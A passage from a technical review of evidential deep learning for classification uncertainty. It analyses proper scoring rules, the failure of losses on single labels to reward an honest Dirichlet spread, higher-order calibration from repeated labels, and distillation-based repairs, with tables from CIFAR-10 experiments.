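|---|---|---|
| Inner, logarithmic | 0.288 | 0.288 |
| Outer, logarithmic | 0.302 | 0.289 |
| Inner, squared | 0.097 | 0.097 |
| Outer, squared | 0.128 | 0.101 |

The inner losses depend only on the mean, so they are the same for both distributions. The inner logarithmic loss is the ordinary cross-entropy loss, one of the candidates that Sensoy and colleagues rejected. The outer losses are lower for the more concentrated distribution. For the squared loss, the difference comes entirely from the variance term. For the logarithmic loss, Malinin and Gales show in their 2019 paper that the outer loss exceeds the inner loss by approximately (1 − m_y)/(2α_y), which shrinks as the concentration grows.

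Sensoy and colleagues' squared loss and the posterior network's logarithmic loss are both outer losses. Jürgens and colleagues also classify the two prior-network losses as outer. This is exactly right for the reversed loss, which equals, up to a constant, a multiple of the expected logarithmic loss minus the entropy of Q. It is only loosely right for the original loss, because that loss averages over the target distribution instead of Q. Inner losses are more common in evidential regression, where the network predicts a quantity instead of a class.

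Neither kind of loss rewards a network for widening Q when data are scarce, and later proofs show that it is hard to design one that does. The spread in the methods above depends heavily on what the developers add to the loss: the penalty on misleading evidence, the target concentrations and outside images, or the limit on the densities.

### The case for a single pass

Supporters of evidential deep learning first point out that it needs little more computation than an ordinary classifier. Gao and colleagues argue that the computation required by ensembles and Bayesian networks has kept them out of wide industrial use. Even the posterior network's density estimates add little computation, since its simplest flow has only 80 parameters per class, while VGG16 has 138 million parameters.

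The mean and variances also have no sampling error, because they follow exactly from the Dirichlet parameters. Ulmer and colleagues add that an evidential network can return a flat distribution when it has no evidence, as in their iris example. The speed advantage is smallest for prior networks trained to imitate an ensemble, because the ensemble has to be trained first, though predictions still take only one pass.

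Supporters can also cite good rankings of unfamiliar inputs, including the results for noisy digits and motor sensors. Posterior networks also did well with gradual changes. When Charpentier and colleagues applied 15 kinds of corruption to CIFAR-10 photographs at five levels of severity, the posterior network's average concentration fell more than that of the other methods as severity increased, while its accuracy remained high.

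Jürgens and colleagues, who criticize these methods, accept that such tasks need only relative uncertainty. For example, a hospital that sends the 5% of scans with the highest vacuity to a specialist uses only the order of the scans, which would stay the same if every concentration were multiplied by ten. But the order is not enough to calculate how much another test is worth, because that depends on the actual variance of θ, which the same multiplication would divide by about ten.

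## Why a loss on observed labels does not reward an honest spread

An evidential network learns its Dirichlet parameters by minimising a loss on class labels, usually with one label per photograph. Ordinary classifiers learn their probabilities in the same way, and with the right loss they do best by reporting the true probabilities. However, no loss on single labels can reward an honest spread in a second-order distribution, although a loss on several labels for the same input can.

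### Proper scoring rules

A loss L(θ, y) is the penalty a forecaster receives for reporting the vector θ when the label turns out to be y. A forecaster who believes that the class probabilities are p expects a penalty of Σ_k p_k·L(θ, k). The loss is a proper scoring rule if, for every p, the honest report θ = p minimizes this expected penalty. It is strictly proper if every other report gives a higher expected penalty.

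The two standard examples are the log loss, −log θ_y, and the squared loss, which sums the squared differences between θ and the vector with a 1 for the observed class and 0 for the others. Both are strictly proper because reporting θ instead of p raises the expected log loss by the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(p ‖ θ) and the expected squared loss by Σ_k (θ_k − p_k)². Both increases are zero only if θ = p.

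The next table gives the expected losses of a forecaster who believes there is a 0.7 probability that a photograph shows a cat. The last column uses an improper loss, 1 − θ_y, which is the chance that a label drawn from the reported distribution would be wrong.

| Reported probability of cat | Log loss | Squared loss | Chance of drawing a wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
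| 0.7 | 0.611 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.765 | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| 1 | infinite | 0.60 | 0.30 |

If a forecaster believes the probability of a cat is 0.7, its expected log loss and squared loss are lowest when it reports 0.7. The chance that a label drawn from the report is wrong keeps falling as the reported probability rises towards 1, so a forecaster minimising that chance should claim to be certain of a cat.

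Training loss has the same form, with frequencies in place of beliefs. If 70% of the photographs of a certain kind show cats, the average loss of a fixed output θ on them is 0.7·L(θ, cat) + 0.3·L(θ, not cat). Minimising a strictly proper loss therefore moves the output towards the label frequencies, even though the training data contain only labels, not probabilities.

### Beliefs with the same mean

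Now let the forecaster hold a second-order belief Q and report a second-order distribution R, which may or may not equal Q. The loss L(R, k) compares the report with one observed label. The forecaster expects to pay

E_Q[Σ_k θ_k·L(R, k)] = Σ_k m_k·L(R, k),

where m is the mean of Q. The spread of Q drops out for the same reason as in a single decision, with the report R as the action.

The coin with 500 heads in 1,000 tosses is described by Beta(501, 501), and the untossed coin by Beta(1, 1). Both beliefs have mean 1/2, so every report has the same expected loss under both, and any report that is best for one coin is also best for the other. A strictly proper loss would have to make Beta(501, 501) the only best report for the first coin and Beta(1, 1) the only best report for the second, which is impossible.

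This argument holds for a loss of any shape. It rules out a strictly proper loss for any family that contains two distributions with the same mean, and the Dirichlet family contains infinitely many distributions for each mean.

A larger dataset does not make the loss reward an honest spread. After 6 heads in 10 tosses, the average loss of a report R is 0.6·L(R, heads) + 0.4·L(R, tails). After 600 heads in 1,000 tosses, the expression is the same, so the best report is too. But the Bayesian posterior from a flat prior is about nine times narrower after 1,000 tosses than after 10.

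A loss can still be proper without being strictly proper. The simplest such loss scores only the mean of R, for instance by its log loss, as ordinary cross-entropy training does. An honest report then has the lowest possible expected loss, but so does every other report with the same mean.

At almost every mean, a proper loss depends on R only through its mean. Honest reports of two beliefs with the same mean must have the same expected loss, because otherwise one of them would be the better report for both beliefs. The two reports could still have different losses on individual labels, one lower for cats and the other lower for dogs, but only where the lowest achievable expected loss, as a function of the mean, has a kink. That function is concave, so the points where it has kinks have zero total volume.

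### Averaging a loss over the reported distribution

Many evidential losses depend on the spread because they average a first-order loss over the reported distribution. Such losses are not even proper. For example, if a forecaster holds the flat belief Beta(1, 1) about a coin, reporting it honestly gives an expected squared loss of 0.667 and an expected log loss of 1. Reporting a point mass at 1/2 gives 0.5 and 0.693, so the forecaster gets a lower expected loss by claiming to be certain that the coin is fair.

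Bengs and colleagues (2022) explain the problem by imagining a learner that must draw its prediction θ at random from R. Log loss and squared loss are convex, so by Jensen's inequality the loss at the mean of R is never higher than the average loss over R. The learner therefore does at least as well by predicting the mean every time. The last column of the table above shows the same effect one level down, where the learner draws a label at random and does best by putting all the probability on one class.

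They set two requirements for a loss in a setting where every label is drawn from the same fixed vector θ*, like repeated tosses of one coin. After N labels, the learner reports the distribution Q_N that minimises the total loss.

- **A1:** The uncertainty of Q_N, averaged over possible samples, never rises as N grows, and at some point it falls.
- **A2:** As N goes to infinity, Q_N converges to a point mass at θ*.

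For a coin, Bayesian updating from a flat prior meets both requirements if variance is the measure of uncertainty, but averaging a convex loss does not. Replacing any report with a point mass at its mean never raises the loss, so a point mass at the observed frequencies is a best report whatever the sample size. After a single toss that lands heads, the learner reports complete certainty that the coin always lands heads. This violates A1 because the uncertainty is zero from the first toss and cannot decrease.

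#### Adding a penalty

Some evidential losses counter this by adding λ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence of R from the flat distribution. Bengs and colleagues prove that A2 fails for large λ, because the report does not converge to a point mass, and that A1 fails for small λ, because the report is always a point mass. Both proofs rely on a point mass having zero entropy, which is correct on a finite grid of values, but on the continuous simplex the divergence of a point mass from the flat distribution is infinite.

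With the actual divergence, a simpler argument also shows that no fixed λ meets both requirements. If λ is zero, A1 fails as before. If λ is positive and the penalty applies to every example, a point mass always has infinite loss, so the report cannot converge to a point mass and A2 fails.

The penalty also makes the spread depend on the true probabilities. Compared with a point mass at the truth, a flat report raises the expected log loss by 0.31 for a fair coin and by 1 for a coin that always lands heads. The learner therefore has less incentive to concentrate its report for the fair coin, even after enough tosses to establish that the coin is fair. Bengs and colleagues suggest interpreting a flat report in this case as knowledge that the prediction hardly matters.

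#### The coin simulation

Bengs and colleagues also simulated coin tosses and searched mixtures of two Dirichlet distributions for the best report under the squared loss. The table gives the average entropy of the best report over ten runs with a fair coin. They measured entropy in bits on a grid of 1,000 values, so a point mass has entropy 0 and the flat distribution has 9.97.

| λ | 10 tosses | 100 tosses | 1,000 tosses | 10,000 tosses | 100,000 tosses |
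|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 7.38 | 6.53 | 4.87 | 3.44 | 1.58 |
| 1 | 9.62 | 8.19 | 6.43 | 4.94 | 3.22 |
| 10 | 9.96 | 9.68 | 8.19 | 6.53 | 4.87 |

The first row confirms that an unpenalised loss leads to a point mass at every sample size. In the other rows, the entropy falls steadily as the tosses accumulate and depends almost entirely on the number of tosses divided by λ. For example, 100 tosses with λ = 1 and 1,000 tosses with λ = 10 both give an entropy of 8.19. This does not match the paper's formula, which applies the penalty to each example, so the penalty would not fade with more tosses. It is the pattern one would expect if the simulation counted the penalty once for the whole dataset. A further row, for λ = 0.00001, does not fit this pattern, which predicts an entropy of about 1.6 at 10 tosses, where the row already has 0.

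The paper describes the reports for large λ and very large samples as "far away from being a point-mass". But an entropy of 4.87 bits on this grid corresponds to a normal distribution with a standard deviation of only about 0.007. The paper's conclusion also says that uncertainty does not decrease with sample size, but it does decrease in the penalised rows.

A penalty counted once per dataset is what Bayes' rule requires. The posterior is the distribution Q that minimises

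E_Q[−log p(all labels | θ)] + KL(Q ‖ prior).

For six heads in ten tosses and a flat prior, the minimiser is Beta(7, 5). This is consistent with the argument from means, because each label's share of the penalty is 1/N, so the loss per label changes with dataset size. Bengs and colleagues consider letting λ shrink as data accumulate, but object that the uncertainty would then be controlled externally. Bayes' rule determines how fast λ should shrink for a coin, but for a network, N would have to be the number of training labels that are informative about a particular photograph, which nobody knows.

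### The attempt to rule out every loss

Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023), in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, looked for a result that would cover every loss. They credit Whitcomb and Benson with noticing a similar problem for one score in 1996. They define the expected loss as above, so it depends on the belief Q only through its mean. The argument from means therefore follows directly from the definition, but their main theorem uses a different argument. For classification, it rules out proper losses, whether strictly proper or not, that meet either of two conditions.

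- **Condition (i):** The loss is almost continuous in the report. For every label, one report has a lower loss than another exactly when its mean gives that label a higher probability.
- **Condition (ii):** For some label y and some reports A and B, A has a lower loss than B on y although its mean gives y a lower probability. In addition, the sum of L(A, k) − L(A, y) over the other labels k is no larger than the same sum for B.

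The first part of the theorem is false as published. With two classes, the squared error of the mean is continuous, and its value for a label falls exactly when the mean probability of that label rises. It therefore meets condition (i), but it is proper. The log loss of the mean is a counterexample for any number of classes. The proof needs a belief that gives the second class a mean probability m below a certain bound, and it assumes that continuity guarantees that such a belief exists. For the squared error, the bound is m/2, so no positive m satisfies it.

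The second part holds with two classes but fails with three. With two classes, condition (ii) implies that A has a lower loss than B on both labels, so someone who believes B would always do better by reporting A. For a counterexample with three classes, let the mean of A be (0.45, 0.275, 0.275), let the mean of B be (0.5, 0.5, 0), and let y be the first class. Under the squared error of the mean, A has a loss of 0.454 on y and B has a loss of 0.5, although A gives y the lower probability. The two sums are 0.70 for A and 1.00 for B. Condition (ii) is met, but the loss is proper.

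These errors do not affect the main point. Bengs and colleagues write that their results "do not completely exclude existence" of a strictly proper second-order loss, but the argument from means excludes it without either condition. Some losses are proper but not strictly proper, and these are useless for learning the spread.

The 2023 paper attributes the difficulty to the loss comparing a distribution over vectors directly with a label, skipping the vectors in between. If a learner could observe vectors θ drawn from Q, an ordinary strictly proper loss, such as the negative log of the reported density at θ, would reward an honest report. Bengs and colleagues argue that such data cannot exist even in principle, because the true vector for a given input is constant. They conclude that learning at this level is "necessarily Bayesian and requires a prior".

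### Two labels for the same input

A model gives the same prediction to many inputs whose true class probabilities can differ. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of X-ray scans for which a model predicts a 50% probability that the bone needs a cast. Every scan might be truly ambiguous, or half might clearly show that a cast is needed and half that it is not, with the model unable to tell them apart.

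With one doctor's label per scan, half the labels are "cast" in both scenarios. A second doctor's independent labels distinguish the scenarios, because the two doctors disagree on half the scans if the scans are ambiguous and never disagree if they are clear.

The calculation that ruled out single labels now gives a different result. A loss on pairs, L(R, (j, k)), has the expected value

Σ_{j,k} E_Q[θ_j·θ_k]·L(R, (j, k)),

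which depends on the variances and covariances of Q as well as its mean. For example, Beta(1, 1) gives probability 1/3 to two heads, 1/3 to two tails and 1/6 to each mixed order. Someone who holds this belief expects a log loss of 1.330 on the pair if they report it honestly, and 1.386 if they pretend to know that the coin is fair. Honesty now pays.

Within the Dirichlet family, the log loss on pairs is strictly proper, because the pair probabilities determine the mean and the variances, which together determine the concentration S. So a network with Dirichlet outputs could, in principle, learn an honest concentration from pairs of labels.

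#### Measuring the error of a prediction

Pairs of labels can also measure how far a prediction is from the true probability. Suppose the true probability of a cast is p, the model predicts q, and each label y is 1 for a cast and 0 otherwise. With one label, the squared error (y − q)² averages (p − q)² + p(1 − p), and we can't tell from the data how much comes from each term. With independent labels from two doctors, the product (y₁ − q)(y₂ − q) averages (p − q)², because the labels' random deviations from p are independent and their product averages zero.

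*Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) uses this product to construct confidence intervals for true probabilities without assuming anything about how those probabilities depend on the input. This is generally impossible with only one label per input. The guarantee applies to the share of randomly chosen inputs whose true probability falls inside the interval, not to each input separately.

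#### Training a model to cheat

Johnson and colleagues train a model to predict two labels for an input, and let it see the first label before it predicts the second. They compare this with a student who copies from a neighbour. If the model already knows the true probabilities, the first label tells it nothing new. If the first label changes its prediction, the model was missing something. The variance of the true probability of label y is

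P(y₁ = y)·[P(y₂ = y | y₁ = y) − P(y₁ = y)].

For the untossed coin, seeing one head raises the probability of another from 1/2 to 2/3. The formula therefore gives 1/2 · (2/3 − 1/2) = 1/12, which is the variance of Beta(1, 1).

Johnson and colleagues call a model second-order calibrated if it reports the mean and covariance of the true probability vectors within each group of inputs it does not distinguish. They prove that this is equivalent to ordinary calibration on pairs. If such a model predicts 50% with a variance of 0.0005, at least 95% of the inputs with this prediction and variance must have a true probability between 40% and 60%.

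The experiments used CIFAR-10H, which has at least 50 human labels for each of 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. The models first trained on other CIFAR-10 photographs with three labels each, and then on half of CIFAR-10H. A harder version of the task added extra classes and scrambled the central pixels of each picture. For the other half of CIFAR-10H, the table compares the variance each method predicted with the actual squared distance between its probabilities and the annotators' votes, summed over the classes. The two numbers would be equal for a second-order calibrated method.

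| Method | Predicted variance | Actual squared error | Predicted variance, harder task | Actual squared error, harder task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of eight networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Evidential network | 0.053 | 0.430 | 0.031 | 0.418 |
| Pair predictor, ordinary network | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.134 | 0.154 |
| Pair predictor with a Gaussian process layer | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

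The pair predictors came much closer than the other methods. The ensemble's error nearly tripled on the harder task. Its predicted variance did not change, because its members agreed on averages that were wrong for individual pictures. All the methods trained on two labels per picture, but the ensemble and the evidential network received them as separate examples and could not use the pairing. Part of the evidential network's large error comes from its poorer probabilities, since it classified 88.5% of the original photographs correctly, compared with about 94% to 95% for the other three.

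The method also works when the label is a whole sentence. Johnson and colleagues trained a small language model on pairs of true statements about requested digits of π. The model had not learned digit 2,506, and it gave the answer "That's the number six" a probability of about 0.010 at first and about 0.033 after seeing the same answer from someone else. The ratio of the first probability to the second is 0.29. If the model is calibrated on pairs, the rate of false statements is on average at most 1 minus this ratio. The bound mostly held in the experiment. Some ratios were greater than 1, which cannot happen with a calibrated model, and Johnson and colleagues attribute this to how hard it is to calibrate predictions over all pairs of sentences.

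### More than two labels

Pairs of labels determine only the mean and covariance of Q. For example, a flat distribution over a coin's chance of heads has the same mean and variance as an even mixture of point masses at 0.21 and 0.79, so no loss on pairs can distinguish them. Three labels per input are not enough either, because both distributions are symmetric and have the same third moment. Four labels are enough. In general, k labels per input determine only the first k moments of Q.

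Ahdritz and colleagues define higher-order calibration as the limit of this sequence. A second-order predictor is higher-order calibrated if the distribution Q it reports for an input equals the distribution of true vectors among all inputs that receive the same Q. Q should be a point mass at 1/2 for the ambiguous scans, and should put half its mass at 0 and half at 1 for the mixed group of clear scans.

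Their method for approaching this goal can start from an ordinary trained classifier:

1. Divide the inputs into groups that the classifier treats alike, for instance by its most likely class and the probability it gives that class.
2. Collect k independent labels for each input in a separate calibration set, and turn them into a vector of vote shares.
3. For a new input, report the collection of vote-share vectors from its group as Q.

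With few labels per input, the vote shares vary more than the true vectors do. If two doctors label an ambiguous scan, the share can only be 0, 1/2 or 1, so it is unreliable even when the true probability is 1/2. Ahdritz and colleagues prove that this extra variation adds an error of at most K/(2√k) for K classes and k labels per input, on a scale where the largest possible error is 2. With ten classes and 50 labels the bound is 0.71, so it guarantees little. The moments of the distribution of true vectors are easier to recover. With two classes, the variance can be computed exactly if the distribution of label pairs is known exactly.

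The bound requires about 1,000 inputs per group to get within 0.1 of the distribution of vote shares with 95% confidence when there are two classes and two labels per input. With ten classes, it requires about 8,200 inputs per group for two labels per input and nearly 13 million for ten.

In practice the method can do better than these bounds. On CIFAR-10H, Ahdritz and colleagues used half the photographs for calibration and divided the inputs into 100 groups. For each group, they compared the average entropy of the vectors in Q with that of the annotators' votes. The estimates became more accurate with more labels per photograph, and the gain beyond two labels was significant.

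All these methods need labels that are independent given the input. If two doctors discuss a scan, or share a mistaken habit, they will agree more often than independent doctors would, and the method will report too much spread. Some outcomes also happen only once, such as the health outcomes that Ahdritz and colleagues give as an example. By contrast, they note, a developer who trains a small model to imitate a large one can get any number of labels from the large model.

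### What the learned distribution describes

A distribution learned from repeated labels describes how true probabilities vary among inputs the model cannot tell apart. Each X-ray has one fixed true vector, but the vectors differ within such a group. Learning this distribution needs no prior, because the variation is real and the labels are evidence of it. The claim that second-order learning must be Bayesian therefore applies only when Q is meant to express uncertainty about one fixed vector, given a limited number of single labels. Even then, one could define Q without a prior as the spread of predictions over fresh training sets, though that is a different quantity.

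More data narrows a Bayesian posterior but does not by itself narrow a higher-order calibrated distribution. In the earlier example, the probability of disease is 0.9 for patients with a certain gene and 0.1 for the rest, and half the patients have the gene. Without the gene as an input, the Bayesian posterior narrows around 0.5 as the number of patients grows. The higher-order calibrated distribution puts half its mass at 0.1 and half at 0.9, so its standard deviation is 0.4 however many patients there are. Only a model that distinguishes the patients better, for instance by using the gene, could reduce this spread.

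The calibrated distribution does not include uncertainty caused by a small dataset. If a developer estimates the distribution from 20 pairs of labels, the estimate may be far off, and the reported spread will not reflect this. The distribution also describes only inputs from the same population as the labeled data. The model could put scans from a new kind of X-ray machine in a familiar group even though their true probabilities are quite different.

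Repeated labels can also supply a prior. Before anyone examines a particular scan, the distribution for its group is a reasonable prior for that scan's true probability, and Bayes' rule can then update it. If the scan comes from the mixed group of clear scans, where 0 and 1 are equally likely, a single doctor's label shows which is correct, whereas in the ambiguous group the probability stays at 1/2.

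## What evidential networks learn, and how they have been repaired

Many evidential losses include a penalty for departing from the flat distribution, which keeps the predicted distribution from shrinking to a single point. Developers usually apply this penalty to every training example, so its share of the loss stays the same however much data they collect. When the rest of the loss is the expected log loss, the distribution that minimises the total can be calculated exactly, and its spread depends on the weight of the penalty, not on the amount of data.

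### Evidence that does not grow with the data

Suppose class k makes up a fraction f_k of the labels observed for a certain kind of input. If the network reports the distribution R for these inputs, its average loss is

E_R[−Σ_k f_k·log θ_k] + λ·KL(R ‖ flat distribution),

where λ is the weight of the penalty. The flat distribution has the same density everywhere, so the divergence equals the average of log r(θ) under R plus a constant, where r is the density of R. Dividing the loss by λ gives

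E_R[log r(θ) − Σ_k (f_k/λ)·log θ_k] + constant.

Up to another constant, this is the divergence of R from the distribution whose density is proportional to θ_1^(f_1/λ) ··· θ_K^(f_K/λ). The minimum comes when R is that distribution, which is a Dirichlet with parameters

α_k = 1 + f_k/λ.

Since the fractions f_k sum to 1, the total evidence is 1/λ, which for a given λ does not depend on the number of examples. The next table applies the formula to a coin that lands heads in 60% of tosses.

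| Tosses | Minimiser with λ = 0.1 | Standard deviation | Minimiser with λ = 1/N | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Beta(7, 5) | 0.137 | Beta(7, 5) | 0.137 |
| 10,000 | Beta(7, 5) | 0.137 | Beta(6001, 4001) | 0.005 |

With λ = 0.1, the network's output represents ten tosses' worth of evidence. After ten tosses, this happens to match the Bayesian posterior from a flat prior. After 10,000 tosses, the output is unchanged and about 28 times too wide. Its mean is also still 0.583, although the data by then clearly support 0.6.

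Setting λ = 1/N recovers the Bayesian posterior for a single coin. But in a network trained on 40,000 photographs, the same setting would give every familiar photograph 40,000 units of evidence, as if all the training labels belonged to that one picture.

If the network is flexible enough, the formula holds separately for each kind of input. A species with 20 training photographs should then get the same total evidence as one with 20,000. The variances can still differ between familiar inputs, but only because the mean predictions differ. A large λ also makes those means closer to uniform when there are many classes. With 100 classes, an input that always belongs to the same class gets a mean probability for that class of only 0.10 at λ = 0.1, compared with 0.99 at λ = 0.0001.

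Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, prove the same result in the limit of unlimited data, with the true class probabilities in place of the f_k. They also show that the result covers several methods with different motivations. Belief matching, which was derived from variational inference, uses exactly the loss above. The posterior network's loss is equivalent to that loss, although the limit on the network's densities can keep the network from reaching the minimum. The reversed prior-network loss is also equivalent on familiar inputs, where 1/λ is the extra concentration that the developer chose for the target.

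With the squared loss, the minimiser has density proportional to exp(−‖θ − f‖²/λ), a normal distribution around the label frequencies, cut off at the edges of the simplex. The same problem remains, because the variance before the cut is λ/2 in every direction, whatever the sample size. A network restricted to Dirichlet outputs learns the closest Dirichlet to this distribution. Shen and colleagues' version of the loss penalises all evidence, while the original 2018 version exempts evidence for the correct class. With that exemption, the optimal amount of evidence for an input that always belongs to one class is infinite, so the network's output depends on when training stops.

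### Experiments on photographs

Shen and colleagues trained evidential networks on increasingly large samples of photographs. Accuracy on test photographs rose, but the average epistemic uncertainty hardly changed. They also found that the networks' estimates of aleatoric uncertainty varied with λ, although aleatoric uncertainty is a property of the data and should not depend on a training setting. This dependence follows from the formula. For a fair coin, whose true entropy is 1 bit, the average entropy of θ under the minimiser is 0.94 bits with λ = 0.1 and 0.80 bits with λ = 1.

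The same networks were often good at recognising unfamiliar photographs. On CIFAR-10, detection improved as λ fell from 0.1 to 0.0001, which raises the target evidence per familiar photograph from 10 units to 10,000. A developer who tunes λ for detection is therefore setting the amount of evidence to improve the detection score.

Shen and colleagues then replaced the loss with a simple regression without a Dirichlet distribution. For each training photograph, the network was trained to match the logarithms of fixed target parameters, 1 + 1/λ for the correct class and 1 for the others. Detection was about as good as before. The regression works only because CIFAR-10 photographs rarely have ambiguous labels. If an input belonged to two classes equally often and λ were 0.0001, the regression would give parameters of about 100 for both classes, whereas the penalised log loss would give about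 5,000.

The next table shows some of their main results for networks trained on CIFAR-10. Each entry is the probability, in percent, that an unfamiliar image gets a higher epistemic score than a familiar one. The last three methods learn from the predictions of other models, which is called distillation.

| Method | House numbers | Clothing | TinyImageNet | Corrupted photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
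| Prior network, reversed loss | 72.6 | 79.8 | 74.0 | 77.6 |
| Posterior network | 94.4 | 89.8 | 86.3 | 96.8 |
| Original evidential network | 96.2 | 90.3 | 86.3 | 98.7 |
| Belief matching | 97.5 | 93.6 | 87.4 | 98.8 |
| Distilled from dropout | 89.1 | 87.9 | 83.9 | 90.3 |
| Distilled from an ensemble | 95.8 | 92.7 | 89.0 | 95.7 |
| Distilled from models trained on subsets | 97.2 | 94.4 | 89.6 | 98.2 |

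For belief matching, the formula gives the optimal spread exactly, so the method's concentrations carry no information about sample size. It still gets higher detection scores than every distilled network on two of the four collections, so a high detection score is weak evidence that a method's spread measures what it should.

The additions that earlier developers relied on did not help consistently either. The prior network, the only one in the table that trained on outside photographs, did worst. Its results depended heavily on batch normalisation, a common step that rescales a network's internal signals, and improved when Shen and colleagues removed it. They also trained a posterior network with only two features so they could plot them. The density estimate was low in empty regions, as intended, but the encoder placed unfamiliar images in the same regions as familiar ones.

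### Comparing the spread with a reference distribution

Jürgens and colleagues propose the reference distribution as a target for judging whether a spread is wrong. The reference distribution at x is the distribution of predictions an ordinary classifier would make there if it were trained many times, each time on a fresh set of N examples. For a fair coin and N = 10, each prediction is the share of heads in ten new tosses, so the standard deviation is 0.158. For N = 1,000, it is 0.016.

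They prove three theorems about how evidential losses relate to this target, the reference distribution. The first concerns inner losses, which score only the mean of Q. With Dirichlet outputs, infinitely many distributions minimise such a loss, so minimising it need not produce the one closest to the reference. The second concerns outer losses, which average a convex score over Q. A point mass can minimise such a loss, which Bengs and colleagues had proved for a single vector of class probabilities and the theorem extends to flexible networks. For any finite dataset, the reference distribution usually has some spread, and a point mass then cannot match it.

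The third theorem deals with penalised losses. Jürgens and colleagues rewrite the penalty as a constraint on the uncertainty summed over all the training inputs, which they call an uncertainty budget. The constraint sets a minimum total, determined by λ, and an outer loss pushes the total down to that minimum. If λ is too small, the total is too small to cover the spread of the reference distribution.

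Suppose a network is trained with an inner loss and the penalty on a coin that has landed heads in exactly half of its tosses. Beta(1, 1) has the right mean and no divergence from the flat distribution, so it minimises both parts of the loss. The network should therefore report total ignorance of the coin's bias, whether the coin has been tossed twice or two million times.

The third theorem is fairly weak as stated. It establishes a mismatch for at least one value of λ, which may be zero, and at least one input. The formula for the minimiser supports a stronger objection, that a single λ cannot suit regions of the input space with very different amounts of data. A coin's reference distribution has a variance of θ(1−θ)/N, and λ = 1/N comes close to matching it. A region with 1,000 relevant examples therefore needs a λ of about 0.001, while a region with ten needs a λ of about 0.1.

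#### The simulation

Jürgens and colleagues also compared the two distributions in a simulation where they knew the true probabilities. Each input x lay between 0 and 0.5, and the probability of the positive class was 0.5 + 0.4·sin(2πx), which ranges from 0.5 to 0.9. They approximated the reference distribution by training an ordinary network on each of 100 separately drawn datasets. They then trained evidential networks of the same design on 100, 500 or 1,000 examples and examined their predictions for x from 0 to 1, half of which contained no training data.

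Without a penalty, the outer loss gave 95% intervals that were almost points. A penalty with λ = 0.01 widened them, but they still differed substantially from the reference at every sample size, most of all where there were no data. According to the formula, this λ gives 100 units of evidence for all three sample sizes, so the standard deviation at a true probability of 0.5 should be about 0.05 for each. Jürgens and colleagues tried six values of λ between 0 and 0.5, and none brought the learned distribution close to the reference.

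In a second experiment, Jürgens and colleagues trained each kind of network 40 times on the same 1,000 examples, changing only the random starting weights. With the inner loss, the Beta parameters varied widely from run to run, as expected if the loss leaves the concentration free. With the outer loss, the average parameters were still growing after 15,000 passes through the data, because the loss favours a point mass, which requires infinite parameters. The penalty slowed this growth considerably and made the inner-loss runs more alike. They conclude that the penalty's main role in evidential learning is to stabilise the optimisation.

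#### Other possible targets

The reference distribution is one choice among several. Jürgens and colleagues call it pragmatic and say that it need not be the true representation of epistemic uncertainty, since it depends on the type of model, the loss and the training algorithm. It also describes how much an estimate varies across datasets, which can differ from how uncertain someone should be after seeing one of them. If a coin always lands heads, every dataset gives the same estimate, so the reference distribution is a point mass even for N = 1. But someone who has seen only one head cannot be certain of the probability of heads, and even after ten heads in a row, the Bayesian posterior from a flat prior has a standard deviation of 0.077.

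The fixed penalty would still give the wrong distribution if the target were a Bayesian posterior or a higher-order calibrated distribution. A Bayesian posterior also narrows as relevant data accumulate, but the penalised minimiser does not. A higher-order calibrated distribution need not narrow, but it should differ between the ambiguous X-rays and the mixed group of clear ones. The formula gives both groups the same distribution because half the labels in each are positive.

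### Why rankings can still be good

These results do not imply that evidential networks must rank inputs badly. The formula applies where there are training data, and the loss does not constrain the output for inputs unlike any in the training set. A network that has learned to produce 10,000 units of evidence for familiar photographs may produce much less when the features it relies on are missing, and that difference is enough to spot unfamiliar inputs.

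Jürgens and colleagues suggest that the scores may estimate how common an input's features are in the training data, though they say this needs more research. Shen and colleagues draw a similar comparison with energy-based detectors. These are ordinary classifiers with an extra loss term that makes the sum of the exponentials of the raw scores large for familiar inputs and small for a set of outside examples. If each Dirichlet parameter is the exponential of a raw score, that sum is the concentration S, so a prior network learns nearly the same thing as an energy-based detector.

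Whether a network's evidence decreases away from the training data depends on the features the network happens to learn, so users cannot count on it. Belief matching did very well on photographs, but on simulated data with three clusters of points, it could not distinguish the clusters from the empty space around them.

### Learning the spread from other models

Shen and colleagues trace the problem to the step that makes evidential learning cheap, which is replacing the distribution over trained models with a single model. Their remedy is to restore that distribution during training. They train many ordinary classifiers, record the vector θ that each one gives for every training input, and train one evidential network to give those vectors a high density:

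loss = −Σ_i Σ_j log q(θ_ij | x_i),

where θ_ij is the prediction of classifier j for input i and q is the network's Dirichlet density.

This repair resolves the theoretical objection, because the network learns its spread from probability vectors instead of single labels, and the negative log density is a strictly proper loss for vectors. If the classifiers agree more as data accumulate, the distribution that minimizes the expected loss becomes narrower. Shen and colleagues confirmed that the network's epistemic uncertainty fell steadily as the training set grew.

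The meaning of the spread depends on how the classifiers differ. In an earlier method by Malinin and co-authors, they differ only in the randomness of training. In another method, they are random parts of one network, selected by dropout. Shen and colleagues train 100 classifiers, each on a different random 80% of the available photographs, so the spread also reflects the choice of data. They call this a bootstrap and present it as a practical way to approximate the reference distribution.

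However, subsets that overlap so much vary less than fresh datasets would. For coin tosses, the share of heads across random 80% subsets has only about half the standard deviation it has across new sets of tosses. A standard bootstrap avoids this shortfall by drawing examples with replacement until the new set is as large as the old one. The loss also covers only the training inputs, so the network has to extrapolate on unfamiliar inputs, where the classifiers' disagreement would be most useful.

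On CIFAR-10, the subset method's average score over the four collections is 94.9, compared with 94.3 for belief matching. Shen and colleagues report a clearer advantage on CIFAR-100, where using more classifiers also helped. The method requires up to 100 extra training runs.

### Fitting a Dirichlet to an ensemble

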